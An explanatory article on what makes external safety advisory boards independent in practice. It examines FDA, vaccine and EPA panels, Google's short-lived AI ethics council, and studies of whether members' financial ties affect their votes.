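# What makes external safety advisory boards independent in practice

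## What an external safety advisory board is and what independence means

An external safety advisory board is a standing group of outside experts who advise an organisation, at its request, on whether its products or conduct are safe. The organisation can reject their advice. Regulators have used such boards for decades, most visibly in medicine, where panels of doctors and statisticians advise on new drugs. Companies also set them up, including several developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some call theirs a panel, a committee or a council, but the name indicates little about how the body works.

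"External" means only that the members do not work for the organisation they advise. They may still own its shares, take its research grants or hope for its contracts, so an external board is not automatically independent.

Other bodies that look at safety have different powers. Members of a committee of company directors, such as a risk committee, owe legal duties to the company and can, with their fellow directors, replace the chief executive. An auditor checks a defined set of facts against a standard, such as a firm's accounts against accounting rules, and signs an opinion on whether they match, but usually doesn't judge whether the firm should launch a product. A regulator can forbid the launch. An advisory board has none of these powers and relies on its members' knowledge, their reputations and sometimes a public platform. Some bodies with similar-sounding names therefore fall outside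 the definition, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects company directors.

### Convener and sponsor

The convener is the organisation that sets up a board and receives its advice. The sponsor is the company whose product or conduct is under review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold, convenes its own advisory panels, and the sponsor is a separate organisation, the drug company seeking approval. The agency has its own interests, including its workload, its reputation and its relations with politicians and patient groups, but it takes no share of the drug's sales. A panel member can also anger the drug company without angering the agency that appointed her.

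When an AI lab sets up its own board, it is both the convener and the interested party. It picks the experts, pays them, decides what they see and writes the question they answer about its product. This complicates copying FDA procedure, because a rule that lets the convener approve the agenda would give that power to the company whose product is under review rather than to a public agency.

### Independence and influence

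Formal independence is independence as written in a charter (the document that sets a board's remit, membership rules and procedures), a contract or a law. An outsider who has the documents can check it quickly. Practical independence, which is harder to observe, is the members' ability to reach and voice conclusions that the convener or sponsor dislikes without losing their seats, their access to information or their chance to speak.

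A board can have either kind of independence without the other. Imagine a charter that guarantees members' "independent judgement" at a company where the chief executive renews each seat every January. Members who have watched a critic lose her seat will doubt that guarantee. The reverse is also possible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), members of US federal committees serve by default "at the pleasure of the appointing or inviting authority". This gives them very little formal protection, yet a tenured professor who does not need the seat may still speak quite freely.

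Influence is the difference a board's advice makes to a decision, and a board can be independent without having any. For example, suppose an AI lab gives five researchers fixed terms, pays them through a trust it does not control, and shares its full test results with them. The researchers advise the lab to hold back a new model for three months, but the lab releases it that Friday.

A second invented lab has adopted all twelve recommendations its board made in two years. The board's members noticed early on that managers welcomed requests for clearer documentation but stopped returning calls when anyone mentioned delay, so they no longer mention it. The lab follows this board's advice because the board avoids recommending anything managers would resist, but in an annual report it would look like the more successful of the two boards.

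Conveners have a reason to want a board that looks independent, whether or not it is. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, note that the FDA cites supportive votes in its public statements to bolster its credibility, as it did when it authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children. This is not improper if the panel could have voted the other way, but it gives the public false reassurance if the panel could not.

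### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In 1972, Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which set the ground rules for panels that advise the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010), many citizens and members of Congress believed that the existing committees were duplicative, inefficient and poorly overseen. Some also thought that the committees failed to represent the public interest, and this suspicion grew because many of them met behind closed doors.

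*Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), the current text in the U.S. Code, requires a membership that is "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It also requires provisions to keep the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice. A committee may not meet until it has a charter on file that gives its objectives, duties, expected costs and likely number of meetings. Most committees expire after two years unless the President or the agency renews them.

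Meetings are open to the public, with advance notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Interested people may attend, file statements and inspect the committee's papers, except where freedom-of-information law exempts them. An agency head can close part of a meeting on certain legal grounds, but must give the reasons in writing.

The Act also gives the government considerable control over committee meetings. The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires a designated federal officer to attend every meeting. The officer must call each meeting or approve it in advance, and can adjourn it after determining that the public interest requires it. The officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the President.

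So a statute that calls for independent judgement lets the convener decide when a committee meets and what it discusses. This makes some sense because Congress was worried about unsupervised committees as well as captive ones, and having a government officer in the room addresses the first worry, though it does little for the second. Congress took nearly the opposite approach to committees of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government under agreements with agencies. An agency may not use such a committee's advice if any agency or federal officer had "actual management or control" of the committee.

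The legal backing for independence is also weak. The federal rules of December 2025, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, require agency heads to develop procedures that protect a committee's independent judgement, but they create no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officials. An AI lab's board lacks even this protection, because the Act covers only groups that advise the President or federal agencies and officers. Its protections have to come from its own charter and contracts.

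### How an FDA committee works

FDA lists 33 advisory committees, and the one for medical devices has 18 panels. A committee usually has nine standing members, including the chair, who serve terms of one to four years. Most members are scientists or doctors, and most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative. The agency may add temporary members for a particular meeting, such as a patient representative or a specialist in a field the standing members do not cover. In September 2026, FDA (2026) announced a recruitment drive for the committees, which it called "independent bodies". Candidates apply through the agency's own portal, and the government fills the seats.

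The director of the FDA division reviewing a product usually decides whether to hold a committee meeting. But before FDA approves a drug whose active ingredient is new to the market, the U.S. Code (2020) requires it either to refer the drug to a committee or to summarise its reasons for not doing so in its decision letter.

FDA then announces the meeting's date and topics at least 15 days ahead. It also screens the members for conflicts of interest, which are ties, usually financial, that give an adviser a stake in the outcome. FDA staff write briefing papers that explain their reading of the evidence. The agency generally publishes these no later than two business days before the meeting, which leaves outsiders little time to study them.

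At the meeting, the sponsor and the agency's staff present their cases, and the chair has to keep the presentations balanced. The public gets at least 60 minutes to speak. The committee then discusses the evidence and, at most meetings about a specific product, votes on questions FDA has posed.

FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that all members vote simultaneously. When members vote in turn, later voters may follow earlier ones, and a passionate audience could make this worse. The guidance advises against secret ballots so that the public can connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. After the vote, someone reads out each member's name and vote, and members may explain their choices. Questions should not be leading. A chair who wants a vote on a question FDA did not ask should first check with agency officials that it is appropriate.

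The vote does not bind FDA, which weighs it together with the discussion and makes the final decision. The agency and its advisers seem to differ over which of the two matters more. FDA says a member's main impact is the contribution to the discussion, "and not the final vote". But in interviews with 30 current and former members for the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87% gave voting the highest score for importance.

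In July 2026, FDA's committee on cell and gene therapies voted 9–3 against recommending deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). FDA had stated in its briefing documents that the therapy missed its main and secondary goals for effectiveness, which the company disputed. The next day, the committee voted 10–3 in favour of RP1, Replimune's melanoma drug, which FDA had already rejected twice.

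### Why independence is hard to measure

Those votes do not establish deference to FDA on one day and independence on the next. The evidence for deramiocel may have been weak, in which case a fully independent panel would have voted the same way. FDA's own view of RP1 may also have softened since the rejections, in which case a vote for the drug would have pleased the agency.

To tell whether the committee voted independently, we would need to know how it would have voted if its members had no ties to the sponsor and nothing to gain or lose from the agency, which nobody can observe. Measuring influence is similarly difficult because it requires knowing what the convener would have decided without any advice.

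Researchers can count how often an agency agrees with its advisers, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the advisers are independent. Daval and colleagues reviewed 409 meetings of FDA's drug advisory committees between 2010 and 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of the votes they could compare. They offer several explanations. The advisers may often have persuaded the agency, they may have accurately predicted what it was going to do anyway, or FDA may have organised committees in ways that favoured the decision it wanted. The first explanation would mean that the committees have real influence and the last that the agency has captured them, and the 88% figure is consistent with both.

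The rate at which an agency agrees with its advisory panel does not show how much the panel influenced it. In a hypothetical example, two agencies each make 100 decisions after a panel vote, and each agrees with its panel 88 times. The first had decided every case before its panel met and never changed its mind, so the panel had no influence. The second initially agreed with its panel on 58 cases, switched to the panel's view on 30 others after hearing the discussion, and overruled the panel on the remaining 12.

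Some agreement would also arise by coincidence. Daval and colleagues report that committees backed 147 of 207 new drug applications and that FDA had approved 162 of them by November 2022. At those rates, votes and decisions would match about 62% of the time even if they were unrelated. The observed 88% is clearly higher, so votes and decisions are correlated, but both may be following the same clinical evidence.

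Votes are a rough record of advice. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* discusses the concern that a yes-or-no vote may not capture the substance of a discussion or the members' uncertainty. For example, the nine members in a 9–3 majority could have been confident or could have nearly voted the other way. The record also covers only the products that FDA chose to bring to a committee, so it leaves out cases where the agency did not seek advice.

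Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that a board is independent. A drug advisory panel may disagree with the agency it advises because its members have ties to the drug's sponsor, or because patients at the meeting have pleaded for the drug. An organization that convenes a board might even welcome losing a few minor disputes because they make the board look independent.

Researchers can still get partial evidence by comparing how members with and without financial ties voted on the same question at the same meeting. Both groups saw the same evidence and wording, although members with ties may differ from their colleagues in other ways too. Outsiders can also check who can remove a member, who pays, who writes the questions and who controls the data, if the convener publishes these arrangements. A board with poor arrangements may still give honest advice, but outsiders then have little reason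 to believe it beyond their trust in the people involved.

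## Who appoints and removes the members

A convener that picks its own advisers can shape their advice without pressuring them. Experts publish papers, give talks and speak to journalists long before they join a board, so the convener usually has a fair idea of how each candidate will vote. It can then get the result it wants even if every member votes honestly.

A convener can change a board's likely verdict by choosing only a few of its members. Suppose that 40% of qualified experts would approve a product and 60% would not. If the convener draws 15 of them at random, the chance of a majority for approval is about 21%. If it gives four seats to known supporters and draws the other 11 at random, the chance rises to about 70%. This can happen without any member taking a bribe or worrying about losing a seat, and interviews would show that all 15 had reached their own views.

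Removing members is a cruder way to control a board than appointing them, because outsiders notice it. It is most useful to someone who inherits a board that a predecessor chose, such as a new chief executive or government.

### Terms, nominations and protection from dismissal

Fixed terms slow a convener who wants to fill the board with its own choices, particularly if the terms end in different years. On a nine-member board with three-year terms, three of which expire each year, a new chief executive cannot appoint a majority until the second round of vacancies. Renewable terms weaken this protection, since a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the person who grants it. A single, longer term removes that reason, though the board then loses members just as they have learned how the organisation works.

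Staggered terms also fail if the convener can add seats or leave them empty. A chief executive who inherits nine hostile advisers could appoint ten friendly ones, or let vacancies build up for two years and fill them all in a month. A charter that fixes the terms also needs to fix the number of seats and set a deadline for filling vacancies.

Requiring outside nominations limits whom an official can appoint. US pesticide law is an unusually strict example. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must choose the seven members of the agency's scientific panel on pesticides from 12 nominees, six put forward by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. The EPA head can still pick the seven most congenial nominees, but cannot appoint anyone else. The arrangement is only as independent as the nominating bodies, and the president appoints the directors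 of both.

An open call for candidates, like the one the FDA began in September 2026, does much less for a board's independence, because it widens the pool but the convener still chooses the members.

All of these limits depend on protecting members from dismissal, because a four-year term gives them little security if the convener can end it after four months. A charter can restrict removal to listed grounds, such as missed meetings, misconduct or an undeclared conflict of interest, and require written reasons. Members of US federal committees do not have this protection by default.

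### The FDA's peptide panel

The FDA's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee advises on which raw ingredients pharmacies may use in compounding, or mixing a medicine for an individual patient. On July 23 and 24, 2026, it considered seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that clinics and influencers promote for healing injuries, improving sleep and slowing ageing. The FDA had restricted them in 2023 because of safety concerns.

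Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, oversees the FDA and wanted the restrictions lifted. He has called himself a "big fan" of peptides (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s peptide push narrowly gains backing from FDA advisers*). In February, five months before the panel met, Kennedy announced that about 14 of 19 restricted peptides would return to legal status (Atta, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the FDA's Peptide Reversal*).

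The committee initially convened with only three voting members, and its roster grew before this meeting, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Compounding at the crossroads* (2026). Of the eight recently appointed members, six run clinics that offer peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026). PBS NewsHour's *FDA advisory panel recommends easing access to 6 out of 7* (2026) reports that the full panel included at least seven doctors or pharmacists with financial ties to the industry, including owners of pharmacies that make peptides and of online consulting businesses that promote them.

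Some FDA officials objected internally before the meeting, according to a Washington Post report that Al-Faruque summarised on July 17. In the week of the meeting, the FDA added several more experts, including academics with no connection to the industry. This may have been an attempt to restore balance, but it left outsiders little time to examine the final peptide panel before the vote. The panel for the melanoma drug RP1, which was due to meet later that month, had a similar problem. The FDA had still not disclosed its roster on July 17, as BioCentury noted in *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026).

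The panel backed six of the seven substances, although FDA staff had recommended against all seven. The staff told the panel that the five studies of BPC-157, the best known of the peptides, were short and small, and that they could find no human studies of TB-500. They also worried about impurities, immune reactions and names so imprecise that a pharmacist could not be sure what a product contained.

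| Peptide | Some of the proposed uses | Vote (for–against) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis, tissue healing | 8–6, 1 abstention | Add to list |
| KPV | Wound healing, inflammation | 8–6, 1 abstention | Add to list |
| TB-500 | Wound healing | 8–6, 1 abstention | Add to list |
| MOTS-c | Insulin resistance, obesity | 8–6, 1 abstention | Add to list |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | 7–5, 1 abstention | Add to list |
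| Semax | Migraine, cerebral ischaemia | 8–5 | Add to list |
| Emideltide | Insomnia, opioid withdrawal | 6–7, 1 abstention | Do not add |

The vote counts for epitalon and emideltide come from Eglovitch (2026), *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list*. DLA Piper reports the epitalon vote as 7–4, which does not change the outcome.

Perrone reports that members with academic backgrounds mostly voted no, and links the result to the number of people with industry connections who had joined the panel. The eight new appointees and the eight yes voters were not necessarily the same people, but the margins were small enough that appointments could have decided the result. On each of the six peptides that the panel backed, replacing two industry-linked supporters with people who shared the academics' doubts would have produced a majority against.

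The appointments did not fully determine the votes, however. Semax received eight yes votes and emideltide six, so at least two members treated them differently or did not vote on both. It is less clear what distinguished emideltide. Its human evidence was very weak, consisting of one patient's case report and two small uncontrolled studies, but this was still more than staff had found for TB-500. Tod Durham of the Foundation for Fighting Blindness voted no partly because approved drugs already exist for emideltide's proposed uses. Approved drugs also exist for insomnia, for which the panel had been asked to consider epitalon.

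Members who voted yes argued that doing so would reduce harm. Many people already buy these peptides from overseas sellers who label them "research chemicals", with no doctor involved and no guarantee of what is in the vial. Haleem Mohammed, a doctor on the panel, asked whether he would do more harm by refusing and pushing patients towards that market. David Pope, chief pharmacy officer of Xifin Pharmacy Solutions, said the decision belonged with the patient, the physician and the pharmacist.

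This argument is reasonable if legal peptides mostly replace black-market ones, but much weaker if they mostly attract new users. Perrone notes that telehealth companies were likely to increase their marketing if the FDA followed the advice. Elizabeth Rebello of the MD Anderson Center, a cancer hospital in Texas, worried that the panel was responding to "market-induced demand" instead of solid science. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacologist at Georgetown University, asked in public testimony whether the government would endorse making heroin because it was cleaner than the street version.

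Appointing people from the trade also has advantages. A panel on compounding needs members who understand how pharmacies compound, and clinic owners know what their patients are already injecting. But such members also stand to gain from wider access. Their honest opinions and their financial interests favoured the same vote, and researchers would need data from many meetings to try to separate the two statistically.

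Atta reports that the committee had rarely, if ever, gone against the staff's written recommendation before. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, called the vote "highly unusual". Judging this panel by its disagreement with FDA staff could overstate its independence, because the staff did not control the agency and their political superior had already announced the policy he wanted.

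He got most of it three months later. On October 28, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) filed a notice, signed by Kennedy, that it does not intend to take enforcement action against licensed pharmacies and doctors who compound the six peptides. Steinzor (2026) points out in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* that the policy came from the secretary's office, not the FDA. The policy requires individual prescriptions, traceable ingredients, quality testing and safety reporting. The FDA still has to write a regulation before any of the six can join the permanent list, which may take one to two years.

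HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) cites the panel's meetings, together with data on use, as grounds for believing that there is "significant interest" in these peptides, but not as evidence that they are safe. The policy covers exactly the six substances that the panel supported. It is unclear how much the panel's advice mattered, because Kennedy made his announcement before the meeting, and the law lets him issue such regulations without waiting for a committee if he finds this necessary to protect public health. The advice may have mattered most for emideltide, which the panel rejected and the policy leaves out.

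The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an advocacy group, has petitioned the FDA to disregard the votes. It argues that the government violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act and federal ethics law when it formed the new panel. The committee is due to review five more peptides by February 2027.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025, Kennedy had remade a more influential committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), by dismissing all 17 of its members. ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines.

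Kennedy cited conflicts of interest as the reason for dismissing every member of ACIP. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that these conflicts were persistent and that the committee had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. But ACIP already required members to declare their interests and abstain from votes those interests affected. A secretary who thought the rules too lax could have tightened them or removed only the members with ties, without also dismissing those who had none.

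HHS also justified the dismissals in its announcement by saying that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that without dismissals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Overlapping terms are meant to cause this kind of delay, but they did not here because the secretary could dismiss members at will.

Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised COVID-19 vaccines or vaccine mandates. One withdrew before the first meeting, and Kennedy added others over the following months. The new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. It replaced the broad recommendation for COVID-19 shots with one that left the choice to individuals and their doctors. In December 2025 it voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns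 and to leave the decision to parents when the mother tests negative for the virus.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts blocked 13 of the appointees from serving. He concluded that Kennedy had not followed the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of balance and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Murphy also blocked the CDC's January cut to the number of routine childhood vaccinations. His order suspended every vote the committee had taken since Kennedy replaced its members, a lawyer for the medical groups said in Fierce Pharma's *Judge pumps brakes on RFK Jr.'s vaccine overhaul*.

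The government filed notice of appeal on April 29 (Bloomberg Law, *RFK Jr. Appeals Decision Halting Vaccine Schedule, Panel Changes*, 2026) and has since narrowed its challenge to the block on the 13 appointees. Its lawyers complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, 2026). A federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on October 6, and no ruling has been reported. Some of the judges seemed uneasy about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law authorised blocking the appointees or what harm the block was meant to address.

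The appeal could decide whether outsiders can challenge appointments at all. In *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), the government's lawyers raise two grounds on which the court could end this part of the case. It could hold that the medical groups lack standing, meaning the appointments have not harmed them in a way that entitles them to sue. Or it could hold that an appointment is not a "final agency action", the kind of completed decision that courts can review. Either ruling would make the balance requirement much harder to enforce, including for the peptide panel's critics.

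Even a successful lawsuit has been a poor substitute for protection from dismissal. The new committee voted on several vaccines in the nine months between the dismissals and Murphy's order, and the order did not reinstate the 17 former members. By early October ACIP had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings, because it had too few remaining members for a quorum and the government feared that the court would block any new appointees too. A board whose members cannot be dismissed without cause would have avoided both problems, but it would also leave a newly elected government with advisers it did not choose.

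### The EPA's grant rule

Kennedy justified removing members by alleging conflicts of interest. In October 2017 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, achieved something similar with a general rule that barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. Scientists who already had both had to give up either the grant or the seat.

Pruitt argued that scientists who depend on EPA money cannot advise the agency independently. By his count, members of three of its boards had received $77 million in EPA grants over three years. The concern is fair in principle, since a researcher who needs the next grant may hesitate to criticise the organisation that awards it. The same concern would apply to an AI lab that funds outside safety researchers and then invites them onto its advisory board.

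But the rule was poorly suited to that concern. EPA grants mostly go to university scientists after competitive review and do not depend on the advice those scientists give on a committee. Ethics rules already kept members from working on matters that would affect their own grants. Pruitt exempted state, local and tribal agencies that received EPA money, although they also depend on the agency. He did not introduce a matching ban for people who worked for, or took money from, companies the EPA regulates.

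The rule removed one group of experts and left another eligible. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that academics' share of the seats on the EPA's main Science Advisory Board had fallen by 27 percentage points. The grant rule may not explain all of the drop, because Pruitt also had ordinary vacancies to fill, but the direction of the change was predictable from where EPA grants went.

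Scientists and advocacy groups challenged the rule in several courts. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York found that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for it, and in April a federal appeals court in Washington faulted the agency for departing from the existing ethics rules without saying why. The courts did not rule out such a ban altogether. In June the EPA announced that it would not appeal the New York decision, which ended the rule.

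In March 2021 Michael Regan, the EPA administrator under President Biden, dismissed all the members of the Science Advisory Board and of the committee that advises on air quality standards. He said this would restore scientific integrity and balance after the previous administration's appointments. In January 2025 the second Trump administration again dismissed all the members of both. Regan may well have had better grounds than his predecessor or successors, but he used the same unrestricted power to dismiss members, and doing so made the next dismissals easier to defend.

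A conflict-of-interest rule is harder to use to remove chosen members if it covers every source of money that could sway a member, including the convener's own grants and the industry's fees. Applying new restrictions only to future appointments also helps, because the convener then cannot write a rule to remove particular sitting members.

### Google's AI council

Companies usually have even more freedom than government agencies, since no statute governs whom they appoint to an advisory board. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider ethical questions raised by its work on AI, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The company chose all eight members itself, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Google planned four meetings that year,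 starting in April, and promised to publish a summary of the discussions.

Two of the choices drew immediate criticism. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed legal protections for transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and many employees were still angry about Google's work on military drones. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days. On April 1 a group of employees published a petition for James's removal, and more than 2,000 of their colleagues signed it.

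The employees argued that James's views disqualified her from advising on technology that could harm the people she had campaigned against. The argument for including her was that AI affects people of every political persuasion, and that a council drawn from one side would have little credibility with the other. Federal law requires balance on government committees for much the same reason. The company had no published selection criteria to defend the appointment with, and no outside body had nominated her, so Google's staff directed their objections at the company.

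Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before its members had met. The company said that in the current environment the council "can't function as we wanted". If Google had removed only James, the other members would have seen that they too could lose their seats over their opinions, but keeping her would have prolonged the revolt and perhaps led to more resignations. By contrast, the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, lasted long enough for members to resign over the company's plans.

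Google abolished its council without dismissing any individual member, so protection from dismissal would not have saved it. A fixed term gives a member little protection if the company can close the board before the term ends. A company that wants its advisers to have secure tenure therefore also has to commit to keeping the board in existence, for instance through a contract that funds it for a set number of years.

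## Whether members' financial ties change their votes

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cited conflicts of interest when he dismissed the vaccine committee, and Scott Pruitt gave a similar reason for barring EPA grant holders. Both men assumed that money changes the advice experts give. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on the FDA's drug panels, because the agency publishes transcripts recording members' votes and declared financial ties.

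A meeting in February 2005 drew wide attention to the question. An advisory panel was weighing the heart risks of the painkillers Bextra, Celebrex and Vioxx. Vioxx's maker had withdrawn it the year before. Ten of the advisers had ties to companies that made the drugs, and they voted 9–1 to keep Bextra on the market and 9–1 to let Vioxx return, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The full panel backed Bextra 17–13 and Vioxx 17–15. Without the ten, it would have voted 12–8 to withdraw Bextra and 14–8 to keep Vioxx off the market.

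The companies' money may not have caused those votes. Drug companies hire specialists who know their products, and a doctor who had prescribed Vioxx for years without trouble might have supported it anyway. Reporters also had more reason to examine a close, controversial vote than a routine one, so the meeting is weak evidence about how often ties change outcomes.

### Early studies of FDA votes

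Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the agency for revealing too little about its advisers' finances. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict. The FDA had committee members stand aside in only about 1% of cases.

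The most widely reported finding was that excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any vote. The Los Angeles Times, in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, reported this as true of all 221 meetings, but the researchers could analyse votes at only 76. Most of the other meetings did not concern a specific product, and some had no yes-or-no vote on a product. Of the 76 votes, 34 were unanimous, so excluding only some members could not have reversed them.

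Excluding members with conflicts would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because removing even unbiased members can shrink the margin. If a panel of 12 unanimously supports a drug, removing three members cuts the margin from 12 votes to nine.

A fairer test compares members with and without ties who voted at the same meeting. For this, Lurie and colleagues calculated a relative risk, the share of members with ties who voted for the drug divided by the share of members without ties who did. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) repeated the analysis in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, written for Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the FDA had hired. They covered 172 meetings up to early 2008, 74 of which came from Lurie's data,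 and added panels on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines.

The table gives both sets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A figure above 1 means members with ties were more likely to support the product. If the interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Members' ties | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
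| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

Lurie and colleagues found that members with ties to the sponsor were, if anything, less likely to support its product. This result is weak because they had only 11 usable meetings for the comparison, while the later analysis had 39, and their interval is wide enough to allow a substantial bias in either direction.

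Members with ties to a rival company tended to support the product under review, apparently against their own interests. Ackerley and colleagues' relative risk for this group falls just short of statistical significance. However, they also ran a simulation to estimate how many yes votes these members would have cast if they had voted like their colleagues without ties. The members cast 95 yes votes, compared with an expected 82.5, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

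The FDA had already argued, from Lurie's data, that members tend to vote against their financial interests and that money therefore does not taint the votes. This assumes that approving one company's drug hurts its rivals, which is not always true, since an approval might also persuade doctors that a whole class of drugs works. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company could instead indicate a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, the competitor result does reflect a bias, but a rule about the sponsor's money would not cover it.

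In the larger sample, excluding members with conflicts would have changed seven of 139 outcomes. Six of these changes would have created or broken a tie. The only full reversal would have been on FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine that a panel backed for young children by 9–6 in May 2007.

Comparing the votes of members at the same meeting also has a weakness, because it can miss their influence on each other. Lurie told the Los Angeles Times that a member without a conflict may be influenced by a neighbour who has one. If the neighbour persuades her to vote for the drug as well, the comparison shows no difference between them.

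### Ties to the sponsor alone

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed far more votes: 15,739, cast by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The earlier researchers had counted both groups as having sponsor ties.

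Her results are odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. Members with ties only to the sponsor had an odds ratio of 1.49 for voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had a ratio of 1.16, which was not statistically significant. The largest ratio, 4.97, was for members who had served on advisory boards only for the sponsor.

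These estimates are less precise than one would expect from a sample this size. Calculated from the published p-values, the 95% interval is roughly 1.04 to 2.1 for the estimate of 1.49 and 1.6 to 15 for the estimate of 4.97. For members with ties to both sides, the interval is about 0.8 to 1.8, so their true ratio could also be 1.49. The results give good reason to suspect bias among members tied only to the sponsor, but much less reason to believe that extra ties to competitors remove it.

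The advisory-board figure is particularly relevant to AI labs because everyone on a lab's own board advises the sponsor. The comparison is imperfect, since Pham-Kanter studied people who advised a company and also judged its drug on a government panel.

Several things could explain the difference between exclusive and multiple ties. A member paid by only one company may feel loyal to it or fear losing the work, while a member with five clients has less to lose by displeasing one of them. Ties to rivals may also pull a member in opposite directions. Members with many ties may also be the most sought-after experts, with reputations to protect. John Calfee, an economist who sometimes consulted for industry, had made a similar argument in response to Lurie's study. He said companies seek out the best researchers, and most leading doctors put their professional reputations ahead of their financial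 interests.

Members' favorable opinions may also have led to their financial ties. A company choosing doctors for its advisory board has good reason to pick people who already think well of its drug, and they would probably vote for it without any payment. This could account for much of the 4.97. To find out, researchers could follow the same members over time and check whether their votes shift after a tie begins. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, instead use data on members' degrees, fields and scientific work in a model that separates skill from bias.

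For someone choosing a panel, the reason members with financial ties tend to favour the sponsor may matter less than the tendency itself. A panel with four people from the sponsor's advisory board is likely to lean towards the sponsor, whether the company's money changed their views or the company chose them because they already held those views.

The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) analysed 5,719 votes from almost the same years, 1997 to 2012, and found no effect. Among scientific experts, 64.2% of those with conflicts voted for approval, compared with 62.6% of those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which is a reason to check the work carefully but does not mean the count is wrong.

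The different result more likely comes from how the institute grouped the ties. Between 2002 and 2012, 89.1% of the conflicts involved a competitor and 24.5% involved the sponsor, which implies that only about 11% involved the sponsor alone. An effect confined to that small group would barely change the average. The institute also reported sponsor ties separately, but more than half of those conflicts also involved a competitor.

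Two of the researchers on that project, Cooper and Golec, later found that the result depends on how a conflict is defined (*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, 2019). Using the FDA's narrow measure, they found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. Under a broader measure, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes, but a clear link for members of the public who testify. The mixed results do not rule out an effect on members' votes, because the main studies draw on overlapping years of the same panels, so they are not separate tests, and a small study can easily miss a modest bias.

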